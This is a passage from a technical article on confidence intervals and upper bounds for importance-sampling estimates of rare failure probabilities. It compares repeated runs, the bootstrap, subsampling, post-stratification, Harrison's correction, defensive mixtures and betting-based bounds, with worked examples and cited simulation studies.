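Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct such cases, and mention an example by Chatterjee and Diaconis, but they have not seen this behaviour in any simulation or application, except with very small samples. Their applications are mostly Bayesian, with a proposal that approximates a posterior distribution reasonably well. The problem is more worrying when estimating failure probabilities, because a search for q may find only one of several ways to fail. In the unseen-region example, 99% of runs with 1000 samples contain only equal weights, so there is no tail to fit and the diagnostic gives no warning.

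Even when the observed tail is representative, k-hat indicates whether to trust an estimate but does not put an upper limit on μ. Yao and Tikhonov describe both k-hat and the largest weight's share as useful qualitative indicators that do not provide a calibrated interval. Their method also fits a Pareto tail, and it uses the slopes of the two densities at each sample to stabilize the estimate of k.

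## Repeated runs and the bootstrap

An obvious check on an estimate is to repeat it and see how much the answer changes. This check can reveal different things depending on whether the user redraws only the samples or also repeats the search that produced q.

### New samples or a new search

The average of ten estimates, each from 1000 samples of the same q, equals the estimate from all 10,000 samples, so repeating the run is equivalent to lengthening it. In the shifted-exponential example with λ = 4, the typical largest of 10,000 weights is 250μ, and weights above that still contribute 10% of μ. The corresponding figure for a single run is 18%. In the 37% of cases where none of the ten runs contains a weight above 250μ, the pooled estimate is typically 0.90μ with a standard error of 0.034μ, and its normal interval, from 0.83μ to 0.97μ, excludes μ.

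Many rare-event methods find q by a search that depends on random starting points or pilot samples. Repeating the search can produce a different q, which may sample failures that the earlier q almost never reaches. For example, a system might have 10% of μ in region A and 90% in region B, with each search producing a proposal that fits one region perfectly and almost never reaches the other. If five of ten searches end in each region, five estimates are close to 0.1μ and five are close to 0.9μ, although each run looks perfect on its own.

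Averaging these estimates gives 0.5μ, half the true value. It is better to treat all the samples as draws from an equal mixture of the ten proposals and recompute each weight as p divided by the mixture density. Only half of the proposals cover a given region, so the mixture density there is half the original proposal density and the weights double. The estimate becomes (0.2μ + 1.8μ)/2 = μ. This requires no new simulations, but it does require evaluating every proposal's density at every sample.

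### What disagreement and agreement prove

Two intervals that do not overlap cannot both contain μ. If the normal approximation held and the standard errors were equal, the intervals from two runs would fail to overlap about 0.6% of the time. But ten runs form 45 pairs, and at least one pair would fail to overlap in about 15% of such sets. With many runs, comparing the spread of the estimates with the reported standard errors is a better check. In the exponential example, the estimates from ten runs have a standard deviation of about 0.11μ when no weight in any of the runs exceeds 250μ. The standard error from a run with no weight above 44μ is typically 0.056μ, about half that spread.

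A run whose estimate is far above the others probably includes a large weight that did not appear in the others. Discarding that run as an outlier biases the average downwards.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Ten runs from one proposal can all miss the same region, as they did 90% of the time in the earlier example. New searches help only if they have a fair chance of ending somewhere else. If ten searches all end in A, the exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence only that a search ends elsewhere less than 26% of the time. If each search has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a region, it takes 59 searches to find it with 95% probability. Neither calculation limits how much of μ the region contains.

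Searches that find different failure regions can still lead to similar estimates. In Owen's example with two equally probable ways to fail, each search would lead to an estimate of about μ/2, whichever region it found. Ten searches would almost certainly find both regions between them, yet all ten estimates would be about half the true value. The user therefore has to compare where the failures lie as well as the estimates.

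### The median run

When k is between 1/2 and 1, most long runs underestimate μ, so the median estimate lies below μ. In the exponential example with λ = 4 and N = 1000, the stable limit gives a median of about 0.90μ.

The median of repeated estimates is less sensitive to extremes than their average, but the average is unbiased only because it includes those extremes. The median of ten runs lies below μ at least 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for their average. The difference grows with more runs. With 1000 runs, the median stays near 0.90μ, while the average is typically about 0.98μ. In the example where q samples region B with probability 10⁻⁵, the median of 1000 runs is 0.1μ, even though about ten runs reach B and bring the average close to μ.

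### An interval from run averages

With R independent runs, one can ignore the standard errors within the runs and use only the R estimates m₁, … , m_R. If m̄ is their average and s_R their standard deviation (with divisor R − 1), the 95% interval is

m̄ ± t·s_R/√R,

where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) gives this interval with about 15 runs as a typical choice, and multiplies the half-width by a safety factor above 1.

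For independent samples from one proposal, the t-interval has no advantage over the pooled normal interval, because it estimates the same standard error from ten run averages instead of 10,000 individual terms. Averaging n terms divides their skewness by √n, but the interval then uses R averages instead of Rn terms, and the two effects cancel exactly in the skewness correction to the coverage. The run averages have the same tail index k as the weights. In the 37% of cases described above, the typical t-interval runs from 0.82μ to 0.98μ, so it also misses μ.

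The t-interval improves on the interval from a single run when the formula s/√N is wrong for reasons other than missing weights. This happens if the samples within a run depend on each other, or if the user wants to include the variation between searches. The run averages must still centre on μ in practice. In the example with five searches in A and five in B, the t-interval goes from 0.2μ to 0.8μ, which is much wider than any interval from a single run but still lies entirely below μ. Self-normalized estimates also have a bias proportional to 1/n, so the average of ten estimates has about ten times the bias of one ratio computed from the pooled samples.

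The strongest evidence for this interval comes from randomized quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces independent samples with evenly spread points and randomizes them as a set. The points in a run are dependent, so estimating the error requires repeated runs. In 2023, L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested three kinds of interval on 2,400 combinations of integrand, method, dimension, sample size and number of runs. A kind of interval failed a combination if fewer than 927 of 1000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true value (Owen, *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, 2025). *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) reports 3 failures for Student's t (all with five runs), 81 for the bootstrap t and 1,689 for the percentile bootstrap, though Owen prints the last figure as 1,698. On this evidence, *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) recommends the plain t-interval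 with at least ten runs.

Owen attributes the result to the run averages, whose distribution in this setting is nearly symmetric with heavy tails on both sides. Student's t intervals are known to cover well for such data. Importance weights have a heavy tail only on the upper side, so the recommendation does not carry over to them.

### Why the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap imitates repeated runs without new simulations. It draws N terms with replacement from the N observed terms, computes their average, and repeats this perhaps 2000 times. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% point of these averages.

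Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap fails when the variance is infinite and the average has a stable limit. As N grows, the distribution of the suitably scaled resampled averages approaches a random distribution, which differs from one data set to the next, rather than the true error distribution. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) shows that the average must have a normal limit even if the bootstrap approximation is only required to hold in probability. This requirement rules out every k above 1/2.

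In the exponential example, the run of 1000 samples with one weight of 250μ gave an estimate of 1.07μ. A resample contains this weight zero times with probability 37%, once with probability 37% and twice with probability 18%, and each copy adds 0.25μ to the average. The resampled averages therefore cluster around 0.82μ, 1.07μ and 1.32μ. A run without a large weight gives a single narrow cluster around 0.82μ. The bootstrap result depends on which large weights the run happened to draw, however large N is. Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, likewise attribute the bootstrap's failure to the extreme observations, which dominate the average but differ greatly between the original sample and the resamples.

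Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025), in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, use the failure as a warning by testing whether a limited number of resampled statistics look normal. If the statistics do not, they reject the normal approximation. The number of resamples must grow slowly enough with N that passing the test does not distort the coverage of the confidence interval computed afterwards. In large samples, the test detects infinite variance, among other problems.

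In the run with a weight of 250μ, the resampled averages have a skewness of about 0.9, which a test on 100 resamples would usually detect. In a run with no weight above 44μ, the skewness is about 0.3, and the same test would usually miss it. The test is therefore least likely to detect skewness in the runs whose estimates are too low.

### Subsampling

Subsampling corrects the bootstrap's failure by drawing smaller samples without replacement. Romano and Wolf (1999) describe the method in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*.

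1. Choose a block size b well below N and draw many subsets of b terms.
2. For each subset, compute √b·(subset average − μ̂)/(subset standard deviation).
3. Take the 95% quantile c of the absolute values of these ratios.
4. Report μ̂ ± c·s/√N.

The ratio in step 2 has a limiting distribution even when the variance is infinite, because a large weight raises both the numerator and the denominator. The user does not need to know k. The proof requires independent terms, k below 1, and a tail regular enough for the average to have a stable or normal limit. As N grows, b must also grow, but b/N must tend to zero.

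This last condition is hard to meet with heavy-tailed weights. Step 2 uses μ̂ in place of μ, which is harmless only if the error in μ̂ is small compared with the error of a subset average. For k above 1/2, the error in μ̂ is about (b/N)^(1−k) times the error of a subset average. With k = 0.75, N = 1000 and b = 30, the ratio is 42%. Reducing it to 10% with the same b takes 300,000 samples, compared with 3,000 if the variance is finite.

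Romano and Wolf tested the method on 1000 data sets of 100 Pareto observations for each of several tail indices. The weights in the exponential example are Pareto observations multiplied by a constant. The constant does not affect coverage, so these simulations also measure coverage for importance sampling. The table gives the matching values of λ. The last column is for symmetric data from a stable distribution with the same k.

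| k | λ | Normal interval | Subsampling | Normal interval, symmetric data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 2.1 | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 0.59 | 2.4 | 75% | 91% | 94% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 68% | 88% | 92% |
| 0.77 | 4.3 | 52% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.91 | 11 | 24% | 61% | 98% |

Subsampling greatly improves coverage for the Pareto data, but its coverage is below 95% in every row. The last column shows that the normal interval undercovers mainly because the heavy tail is on one side.

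The user also has to choose the block size b. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026), which applies subsampling to forecast comparisons, notes that the theory permits any b that grows more slowly than N, but that results in finite samples depend on the choice. Romano and Wolf compute the interval for a range of block sizes and choose one where the endpoints change least, though they don't claim that this rule is optimal.

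Cornea and Davidson found subsampling unreliable except in very large samples. They instead estimate the tail index and the asymmetry, simulate data from the matching stable distribution, and use those simulations to estimate the distribution of the t-statistic. This works better, but it fails when k is close to 1 and the data are heavily skewed, as importance weights are.

Neither method can account for failures that don't appear in the run's samples. If all the observed terms are equal because q misses a region, every subset has a standard deviation of zero, which leaves nothing to calibrate.

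Subsampling also assumes that the user fixes N in advance. Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026), in *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping*, show that the interval's coverage can be wrong if the run stops once the interval is narrow enough. With infinite variance, the stopping time depends on the same large weights as the estimate, so it stays random even for a small target width, whereas with finite variance it would be nearly predictable.

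Blanchet and colleagues run shorter, independent simulations alongside the main one, each with the same kind of stopping rule but a looser tolerance. They use the quantiles of the final t-statistics from these short runs to build the main interval. They prove that the coverage approaches the stated level as the target width tends to zero, whether the variance is finite or infinite. Together, the short runs use as many samples as the main run, which doubles the total computation.

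### Owen's study of bootstrap t intervals

When the variance is finite, the bootstrap can correct for skewness. The bootstrap t method computes a t-statistic in each resample and uses the quantiles of these statistics in place of ±1.96. With enough finite moments, this removes the leading skewness error at each end of the interval. Hall's theory assumes eight finite moments, which means k below 1/8.

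The exponential example with λ = 1.1 meets this condition. According to Hall's expansions, with 100 samples the normal interval lies entirely below μ in about 5.8% of runs and entirely above it in 1.2%. For the bootstrap t interval, both figures are about 2.9%.

Owen's 2025 study examines much smaller samples, of 2 to 20 observations. It uses seven distributions, 10,000 data sets of each size and 2000 resamples per data set. It also varies how the bootstrap reweights the data. Ordinary resampling weights each observation by the number of times it is drawn, while other versions replace these counts with random weights that have mean 1 and variance 1. These resampling weights are unrelated to the importance weights p/q. The table gives results for ten observations from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

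| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap t, multipliers 0 or 2 | 98.8% | 4.70 |
| Bootstrap t, ordinary resampling | 94.2% | 1.87 |
| Bootstrap t, beta multipliers | 93.1% | 1.52 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 |
| Bootstrap t, log-normal multipliers | 84.1% | 1.01 |

BCa is a percentile interval adjusted for bias and skewness. Owen proposes the beta multipliers, which are often close to zero but never exactly zero, so the interval always has a finite length. They also have a skewness of 1, which the correction at each end of the interval requires. The heavy-tailed log-normal multipliers have a skewness of 4 and give the lowest coverage.

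Multipliers at or near zero help because some resamples then nearly omit the largest observations. Those resamples have a small standard deviation and an extreme t-statistic, which widens the interval. In effect, the method estimates how misleading the data would have been without their largest values, but it cannot do this for values that the data never contained.

The figures for Student's t also apply to intervals computed from a few skewed run averages. If ten run averages followed an exponential distribution, a nominal 95% t-interval would cover the true mean 90% of the time.

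Owen's hardest case is log-normal data with σ = 1, which have a skewness of 6.2. For samples of 10 to 20, only the bootstrap intervals with multipliers of 0 or 2 reached 95% coverage, and Student's t intervals fell far short. Log-normal importance weights with σ = 3 have a skewness about 100,000 times as large.

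## Simulation studies that measured coverage against a known answer

Repeated runs on a problem with a known answer, like those of Romano and Wolf, measure the coverage of an importance-sampling interval directly. With 1000 repetitions, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect serious undercoverage. Whether the measured coverage also applies to a failure probability depends on the weights and the quantity estimated.

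### Post-stratified importance sampling

Yao and Tikhonov propose an interval based on an idea from opinion polling. A pollster whose sample contains too few young people can estimate the average answer within each age group, then combine these averages using each group's true share of the population. Yao and Tikhonov do this with the importance weight in place of age.

Let m(w) be the average of h, the quantity of interest, among samples with weight w. For a failure probability, m(w) is the fraction of them that fail. If f(w) is the density of the weights under q, then

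μ = ∫ m(w)·w·f(w) dw.

At every point with weight w, p equals w times q. Points with the same weight therefore occur in the same proportions under both distributions, so m(w) can be estimated from unweighted samples of q. The integral includes the factor w because a weight of w is w times as probable under p as under q. The method has four steps.

1. Fit a smooth curve m(w) to the observed weights and outcomes by Gaussian process regression, a flexible Bayesian method, usually on the scale of log w.
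2. Fit the density f(w), with a generalized Pareto tail for the largest weights (the same number as in Pareto smoothing) and a mixture of truncated normal distributions for the rest.
3. Compute the one-dimensional integral numerically. If p or q is known only up to a constant, divide by the integral of w·f(w).
4. Repeat step 3 with random draws from the Bayesian fits, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

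Ordinary importance sampling is the special case where the curve passes through every observed outcome and f puts equal mass on each observed weight.

If m(w) were known exactly, the method would remove all the variation in h among samples of equal weight. Yao and Tikhonov calculate the gain when p and q are normal distributions that differ by a shift u in d dimensions, and h is a linear function in a random direction. The average variance falls by a factor of (d + |u|²)/(1 + |u|²), which is 6.4 for a shift of 0.4 in each of 50 coordinates. There is no gain if h depends only on the position along the shift, because the weight then determines h. Rare-event proposals usually shift p towards the failures, so they are often close to this case.

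### The coverage test

For the coverage test, p and q are normal distributions with 32 independent coordinates centred on zero. Each coordinate has variance 1 under q and 1/(1−k) under p, which gives the weights a tail index of exactly k. Yao and Tikhonov drew 10,000 samples and estimated the mean of the first coordinate, whose true value is 0.

At k = 0.25, the self-normalized, Pareto-smoothed and post-stratified intervals all had roughly their stated coverage. At k = 0.75, the self-normalized and Pareto-smoothed intervals were "severely overconfident", while the post-stratified intervals stayed close to the stated levels. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give coverage figures or the number of repetitions. Post-stratification also did best at k = 0.75 on a score for 90% intervals that penalizes both width and misses, and Pareto smoothing came second.

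The second setting is much harder than one would expect from k = 0.75. A direct calculation shows that between their 97th and 99.99th percentiles, the weights grow like Pareto weights with k of about 1.5. About 98% of the probability under p lies where the weights exceed the typical largest weight in a run, compared with 1% in the setting with k = 0.25. A user who followed the usual k-hat threshold would reject such a run.

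The new intervals can still be accurate because the problem is symmetric. The weight depends only on a sample's distance from the centre, and at every distance the first coordinate averages zero. The true curve m(w) is therefore zero everywhere, and so is the integral, whatever the distribution of the weights. A poor fit to the tail has little effect on the intervals' accuracy here, provided the fitted regression curve is nearly flat.

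The failure of the self-normalized interval looks odd at first, since Romano and Wolf found that the normal interval covers well for symmetric heavy-tailed data. The difference comes from the standard error of a self-normalized estimate,

SE² = Σ w̄ᵢ²·(hᵢ − μ̃)²,

where w̄ᵢ is a sample's share of the total weight. Suppose one sample has a share v and the value h₁, and the others average about zero and add little to the sum. The estimate is then about v·h₁ and the standard error about v·(1−v)·|h₁|. The true value of zero lies 1/(1−v) standard errors away, which is more than 1.96 once v exceeds 0.49. A dominant sample pulls the estimate towards its own value, and the formula mistakes the small remaining difference for precision.

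### From a symmetric mean to a failure probability

In the shifted-exponential example every sample fails, so m(w) = 1 for every weight. The regression then contributes nothing, and the estimate depends entirely on the fitted distribution of the weights. (A proposal that samples only failures violates the paper's assumptions, but the integral still equals μ.)

The random draws in step 4 all use the same fitted Pareto tail, so the interval omits the uncertainty in k. This matters because the average excess over the threshold is proportional to 1/(1−k). With 1000 samples and a true k of 0.75, an ordinary Pareto fit estimates k with a standard error of 0.18. The factor 1/(1−k) is 2.3 if the estimate is one standard error too low and 14 if it is one standard error too high. Yao and Tikhonov also use the slopes of p and q, which may reduce the error in k but does not remove it.

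The range of the integral matters too. One scheme they prove converges integrates only up to the largest observed weight. With λ = 4 and N = 1000, stopping at the typical largest weight leaves out 18% of μ. Neither problem would show up in a test where m(w) is zero everywhere.

In a separate experiment, they did estimate a tail probability, that of the first coordinate exceeding 2. The event is not rare, with a probability of 4% for k = 0.25, 9% for k = 0.55 and 16% for k = 0.75. At the higher values of k, the post-stratified estimate had a substantially smaller root mean squared error than the other two, although the error of all three fell only slowly with more samples. They did not report coverage for this experiment.

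Coverage for this probability would have been a harder test, because m(w) rises with the weight. With 32 coordinates, 10,000 samples and k = 0.75, about 9% of points at the typical largest weight have a first coordinate above 2, compared with 16% under p overall, so the regression has to extrapolate well beyond the data.

Yao and Tikhonov note that their intervals are Bayesian credible intervals, which have no guaranteed coverage over repeated runs. Their method also assumes smooth densities that are positive everywhere, which excludes token sequences. The integral has an equivalent for discrete data, but using it would require a different model of the weights. In one of their five applications to Bayesian models, the proposal missed the region that holds most of the target's probability, and all three methods had a bias that more samples did not remove.

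### Adding the observation to the sample

Harrison (2010), in *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling*, obtains guaranteed coverage for a related problem. A p-value is the probability, under a null hypothesis p, of a test statistic t at least as large as the observed one. It resembles a failure probability whose threshold comes from the data. Harrison's correction adds the observed data x to the n importance samples y₁, … , yₙ as one more weighted point:

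p* = [w(x) + sum of w(yᵢ) over samples with t(yᵢ) ≥ t(x)] / [w(x) + sum of all w(yᵢ)].

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p* is at most 5% is itself at most 5%, and the same holds for any other level. We can see why by pooling the observation with the n samples and ignoring which is which. One of these n + 1 points comes from p and the others come from q. The chance that a particular point is the one from p equals its share of the total weight.

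The points are ranked by their test statistic, largest first. If a given point is the observation, p* is the combined share of the weight held by that point and all those ranked above it. The points where this running total is at most 5% together hold at most 5% of the weight, so the observation is one of them with probability at most 5%. The argument does not involve the variance of the weights, so it holds for any tail index and any n.

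A confidence interval for a parameter consists of all the values that such a test does not reject. Harrison tried this on a logistic model for yes/no answers in 200 rows and 10 columns, with a true coefficient of 2. The proposal was a mixture of 601 distributions designed for coefficients from −6 to 6, so one set of samples could be used to test every value. The table gives the results for nominal 95% intervals over 1000 repetitions, each with new data and new importance samples.

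| Importance samples | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Median length, uncorrected | Median length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.1% | 99.3% | 0.36 | 2.10 |
| 50 | 77.9% | 98.0% | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 87.9% | 96.9% | 1.10 | 1.38 |

The corrected interval is almost six times as long as the uncorrected one with 10 samples, but only a quarter longer with 100.

Another of Harrison's experiments tested normal upper limits for p-values. It involved 10,000 hypothesis tests, and the null hypothesis was true in 9,990 of them. Harrison rejected a hypothesis when the upper limit for its p-value fell below a threshold so strict that fewer than one true hypothesis should have a p-value that small. This rejected 4,545 true hypotheses with 10 samples per test, 585 with 100 samples, and none with 1,000. The false rejections occurred because the proposal favoured very large test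 statistics, which have tiny weights, so a short run often gave a tiny estimate with a tiny standard error even when the true p-value was large. The corrected p-values led to no false rejections at any sample size.

Even with the correction, p* can be smaller than the p-value of the observed data. In an example with tables of zeros and ones, Harrison drew 20 million samples and got an estimate of 0.068 with a standard error of 0.013. The normal interval, 0.043 to 0.093, excludes the true value of 0.107. The usual effective sample size was 988, and the running estimate seemed to have stabilized.

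The corrected value was also 0.068, but it was 0.39 for a different table with the same test statistic and hence the same true p-value. The guarantee applies to the average over data sets that the null hypothesis might produce, and some of these have a large weight w(x) that raises p*.

For this reason the method does not apply directly to a failure probability, which is a fixed number with no observation from p to add. An engineer who has a record of a real failure can still use that failure's weight to check the run. Under Beh and colleagues' condition, the weights of almost all real failures should be far below Nμ. If the recorded failure's weight is near or above N·μ̂, the run is probably too short.

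### Moderate weights in drug-trial comparisons

Confidence intervals can undercover even without extreme weights. Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, studies a method for comparing two drugs tested in separate trials. A company has the patient records from its own trial but only published averages from the competitor's. It reweights its own patients so that their averages for characteristics such as age match the competitor's, then compares the treatment effects.

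The study simulated 5,000 data sets for each of six scenarios, which combined 140 or 200 patients in the company's trial with strong, moderate or poor overlap between the two patient groups. The 95% intervals used a normal approximation with a bootstrap standard error. Coverage of the standard method was detectably below 95% in five of the six scenarios. With 140 patients and poor overlap, it was 90.0%, compared with 91.7% for a two-stage version that also corrects for chance differences between the treatment groups.

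The weights in this worst case are approximately log-normal, and a direct calculation gives a standard deviation of only 1.1 on the log scale. The corresponding effective sample size is about 42. Remiro-Azócar suggests that the normal approximation may be at fault when the effective sample size is this small and a t-distribution might work better, though it is unclear how many degrees of freedom to use.

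Capping the largest 5% of the weights added bias but improved coverage in the scenarios with poor overlap, which Remiro-Azócar finds surprising. The bias was small compared with the random error. For the standard method with 140 patients, it was 0.157, or 0.28 standard errors, and a bias of that size lowers the coverage of a normal interval by only about one percentage point. Capping always biases an estimate of a failure probability downwards, so a similar gain in two-sided coverage could still come with more intervals that lie below μ.

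### Rare events with bounded weights

A good proposal can make the normal interval reliable even for small probabilities. In *Efficient Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation with Applications*, Fuh, Teng and Wang (2013) estimated the probability that a noncentral chi-squared variable exceeds a threshold. Their proposal multiplies the density of p by e^(θx) and rescales it, with θ chosen to minimize the estimator's variance. Since θ is positive, the weight falls as x rises, so no value above the threshold has a larger weight than the threshold itself.

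The study used one run of 10,000 samples for each of 20 settings, with true probabilities from 10⁻⁴ to 0.1. All 20 estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At a true probability of 10⁻⁴, the relative standard error was about 3%, whereas plain simulation with the same number of samples produced between zero and two failures. Twenty intervals are a small test of coverage, because all of them would contain the true value 36% of the time if the true coverage were 95%, and still 5% of the time if it were 86%.

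### The measurements side by side

The table includes one of Romano and Wolf's results for comparison.

| Study | Quantity estimated | Tail of the weights | N | Stated coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and Wolf | Mean of Pareto data | k = 0.77 | 100 | 95% | Normal 52%, subsampling 82% |
| Yao and Tikhonov | Mean of a symmetric variable | k = 0.25 | 10,000 | Range of levels | All three methods close to stated |
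| Yao and Tikhonov | Mean of a symmetric variable | k = 0.75 | 10,000 | Range of levels | Self-normalized and smoothed far below, post-stratified close |
| Harrison | Coefficient of a logistic model | Not reported | 100 | 95% | Uncorrected 87.9%, corrected 96.9% |
| Remiro-Azócar | Difference between two drugs | Log-normal, σ about 1.1 | 140 | 95% | Standard 90.0%, two-stage 91.7% |
| Fuh and colleagues | Probabilities from 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 | Bounded among failures | 10,000 | 95% | 20 of 20 intervals, one per setting |

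Only Romano and Wolf's result applies directly to a failure probability with heavy-tailed weights, whatever the size of μ. No comparable measurement exists for the post-stratified method, although getting one from the exponential example would take little computation. Such a test should count the intervals that fall below μ separately from those that fall above it.

Simulation studies usually use proposals that reach every important region, and coverage can be far lower when a proposal misses one. In the unseen-region example, the normal interval covers μ in only 1% of runs of 1000 samples, because the other 99% draw no samples from the region that holds most of μ.

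## Upper bounds with finite-sample guarantees, and what they cost

Bahadur and Savage's argument rules out a guaranteed upper bound when the weights can be arbitrarily large, so the user must know some fact before sampling, usually a limit on the weights.

### The defensive mixture

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed limiting the weights by drawing a fixed share of the samples from p itself. Let g be a distribution that targets failures, and α its share of the samples. The proposal is

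q(x) = α·g(x) + (1−α)·p(x).

Since g(x) is never negative, q(x) is at least (1−α)·p(x). Hence

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) ≤ 1/(1−α) = W.

If half of the samples come from p, no weight exceeds 2.

Similarly, q(x) is at least α·g(x), so the average of z² is at most 1/α times its value under g alone, and mixing p into a good g adds little error. Hesterberg estimated a probability of 1% with 40 samples and repeated this 2000 times for each proposal. In squared percentage points, the mean squared error was 0.068 with g alone, 0.075 with 10% of the samples from p, and 0.13 with half from p, compared with 2.475 for plain simulation. Hesterberg generally takes between 10% and 50% of the samples from p, and recommends the lower end for estimating a single small probability.

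The mixture limits the variance even if g is poor. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, quote a bound showing that, for a rare event and an equal mixture, the variance is at most about twice that of plain simulation. They also describe a refinement from Owen and Zhou (2000), which uses the fact that g(x)/q(x) has a mean of exactly 1 under q. In any one run the sample average differs slightly from 1, and a regression uses the difference to correct the estimate. With the best regression coefficient, the variance is no larger than that from keeping only the samples from p or only those from g, whichever is better.

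In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), two of the learned proposals without this protection returned an estimate of exactly zero on a benchmark with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 2.3×10⁻⁴. A defensive version of another proposal never returned zero on a different benchmark with 20 random seeds per setting. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) allows the protective component to be any fixed density that is positive everywhere and has suitable tails, not just p, but its error bound then depends on how accurately the learned density was fitted, which users seldom know.

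A defensive mixture is useful because it gives a known W, which makes guaranteed bounds possible, but it does not repair the normal interval. When μ is 10⁻⁶, a weight of 2 is still two million times μ. In the unseen-region example, the failures that the run misses would have a weight of only 0.09, so a limit of 2 does not affect them.

### A bound from the observed variance

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, check sets of starting states from which a controller is supposed to keep a system safe. They combine a defensive mixture with an inequality for variables between 0 and 1, which comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Dividing each weighted failure term by W brings it into this range. After multiplying the result by W again, their proof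 gives

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N−1))

with probability at least 1−β, where V is the sample variance of the terms z.

For β = 0.05, the middle term is 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a one-sided normal limit. The last term allows for failures that the run may have missed. It does not depend on the data, so it stays the same even when the run contains no failures and V is zero.

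*Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) attributes some of the excess width to the 2 in ln(2/β), which appears because the proof splits the error probability equally between the estimate and the variance. In large samples, this makes the interval about 11% wider than necessary at β = 0.05, and a sharper version removes this extra width.

### The price of a bound of 10⁻⁶

With W = 2 and β = 0.05, the fixed term is

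7 · 2 · ln(40) / (3N) = 17.2/N.

Getting the upper bound down to 10⁻⁶ takes 1.7×10⁷ samples, however good the proposal g is. Plain simulation needs only 3×10⁶ samples if none of them is a failure, because N failure-free samples give an upper bound of 3.0/N.

A better inequality can reduce this price only to a certain point. Suppose all failures lie in a region where the weight is W, and q reaches this region with probability r. The failure probability is then W·r. A run misses the region with probability (1−r)^N, or about e^(−Nr), which is more than β whenever r is below ln(1/β)/N. If the method reported a bound below W·r after a run without failures, it would be wrong more often than it is allowed to be. Letting r rise to its limit gives

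smallest valid bound after a run without failures ≈ W·ln(1/β)/N.

For W = 2 this is 6.0/N. A bound of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes at least 6 million samples, twice as many as in plain simulation.

With a defensive mixture, the weight is close to W wherever g has little probability compared with p. Almost all samples that land there come from p, so in that region the method amounts to plain simulation with (1−α)N samples. The samples from g do not help rule out failures that g was not designed to find. A user who wants a guarantee should therefore take more samples from p than Hesterberg's advice for small probabilities suggests. Taking only 10% of the samples from p raises W to 10 and the smallest possible bound to 30/N.

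### Does the weighted bound converge faster?

Dietrich and colleagues argue that if g matches the failure region, V approaches zero and the bound converges to μ at the rate 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain simulation. But V cannot approach zero when the mixture contains p, because some samples then always land outside the failure region. Even the ideal g gives

V = μ²·(1−r)/r, with r = α + (1−α)μ,

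where r is now the probability that a sample from q fails. In an equal mixture, V is about μ² for small μ, so the middle term falls like 1/√N. It overtakes the fixed term only after about 40/μ² samples. Until then, the gap between the bound and μ shrinks at nearly the rate 1/N because the fixed allowance makes up most of it. The bound from plain simulation also falls like 1/N as long as the run contains no failures. A steep slope is thus no evidence that a bound is tight, and the values at a given N are a better comparison.

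In the first of Dietrich and colleagues' two experiments, a car follows another and must brake in time. The set of starting states to be certified is based on a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the simulated car manages only 3, so some starts near the edge of the set end in a collision. They located these starts with a Gaussian process, enclosed them in a polygon and used the uniform distribution over the polygon as g. The true failure probability was 0.00845. On a log-log plot, the weighted bound approached this value with a slope near −1, and the binomial bound from plain simulation approached it with a slope near −0.5.

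These slopes fit the calculation, since 40/μ² is about 560,000 here. For an equal mixture, an ideal g and 95% confidence, the weighted bound falls below the other bound after about 14,000 samples. A plain simulation with that many samples would produce about 120 failures, enough for a good estimate on its own.

The second experiment tests whether a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables stays within a height range. With a million samples, 15% of them from g, and β = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143, while the true probability was about 0.0137. The estimate in this run was probably a little low, because even an ideal g would give a weighted bound of about 0.0139 on average with these settings, and the learned failure set missed some failures. Plain simulation would still need about 7 million samples for a bound of 0.0139. But failures with a probability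 near 1% are not rare, and neither experiment comes near the range where the fixed term determines the result.

### Betting on the mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct bounds from a series of imaginary bets. To test whether μ could be as large as m, the player starts with a stake of 1. Before each sample the player chooses a bet b, and the sample multiplies the stake by

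1 + b·(m − z)/W.

The bet must be small enough that the stake never becomes negative. If μ is m or more, the player cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/β is at most β. Once the stake reaches 20, the user can therefore reject m with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the smallest m that the user can reject. It remains valid even if the user checks it after every sample and stops at any time, so it avoids the bias that stopping rules introduce into the normal interval.

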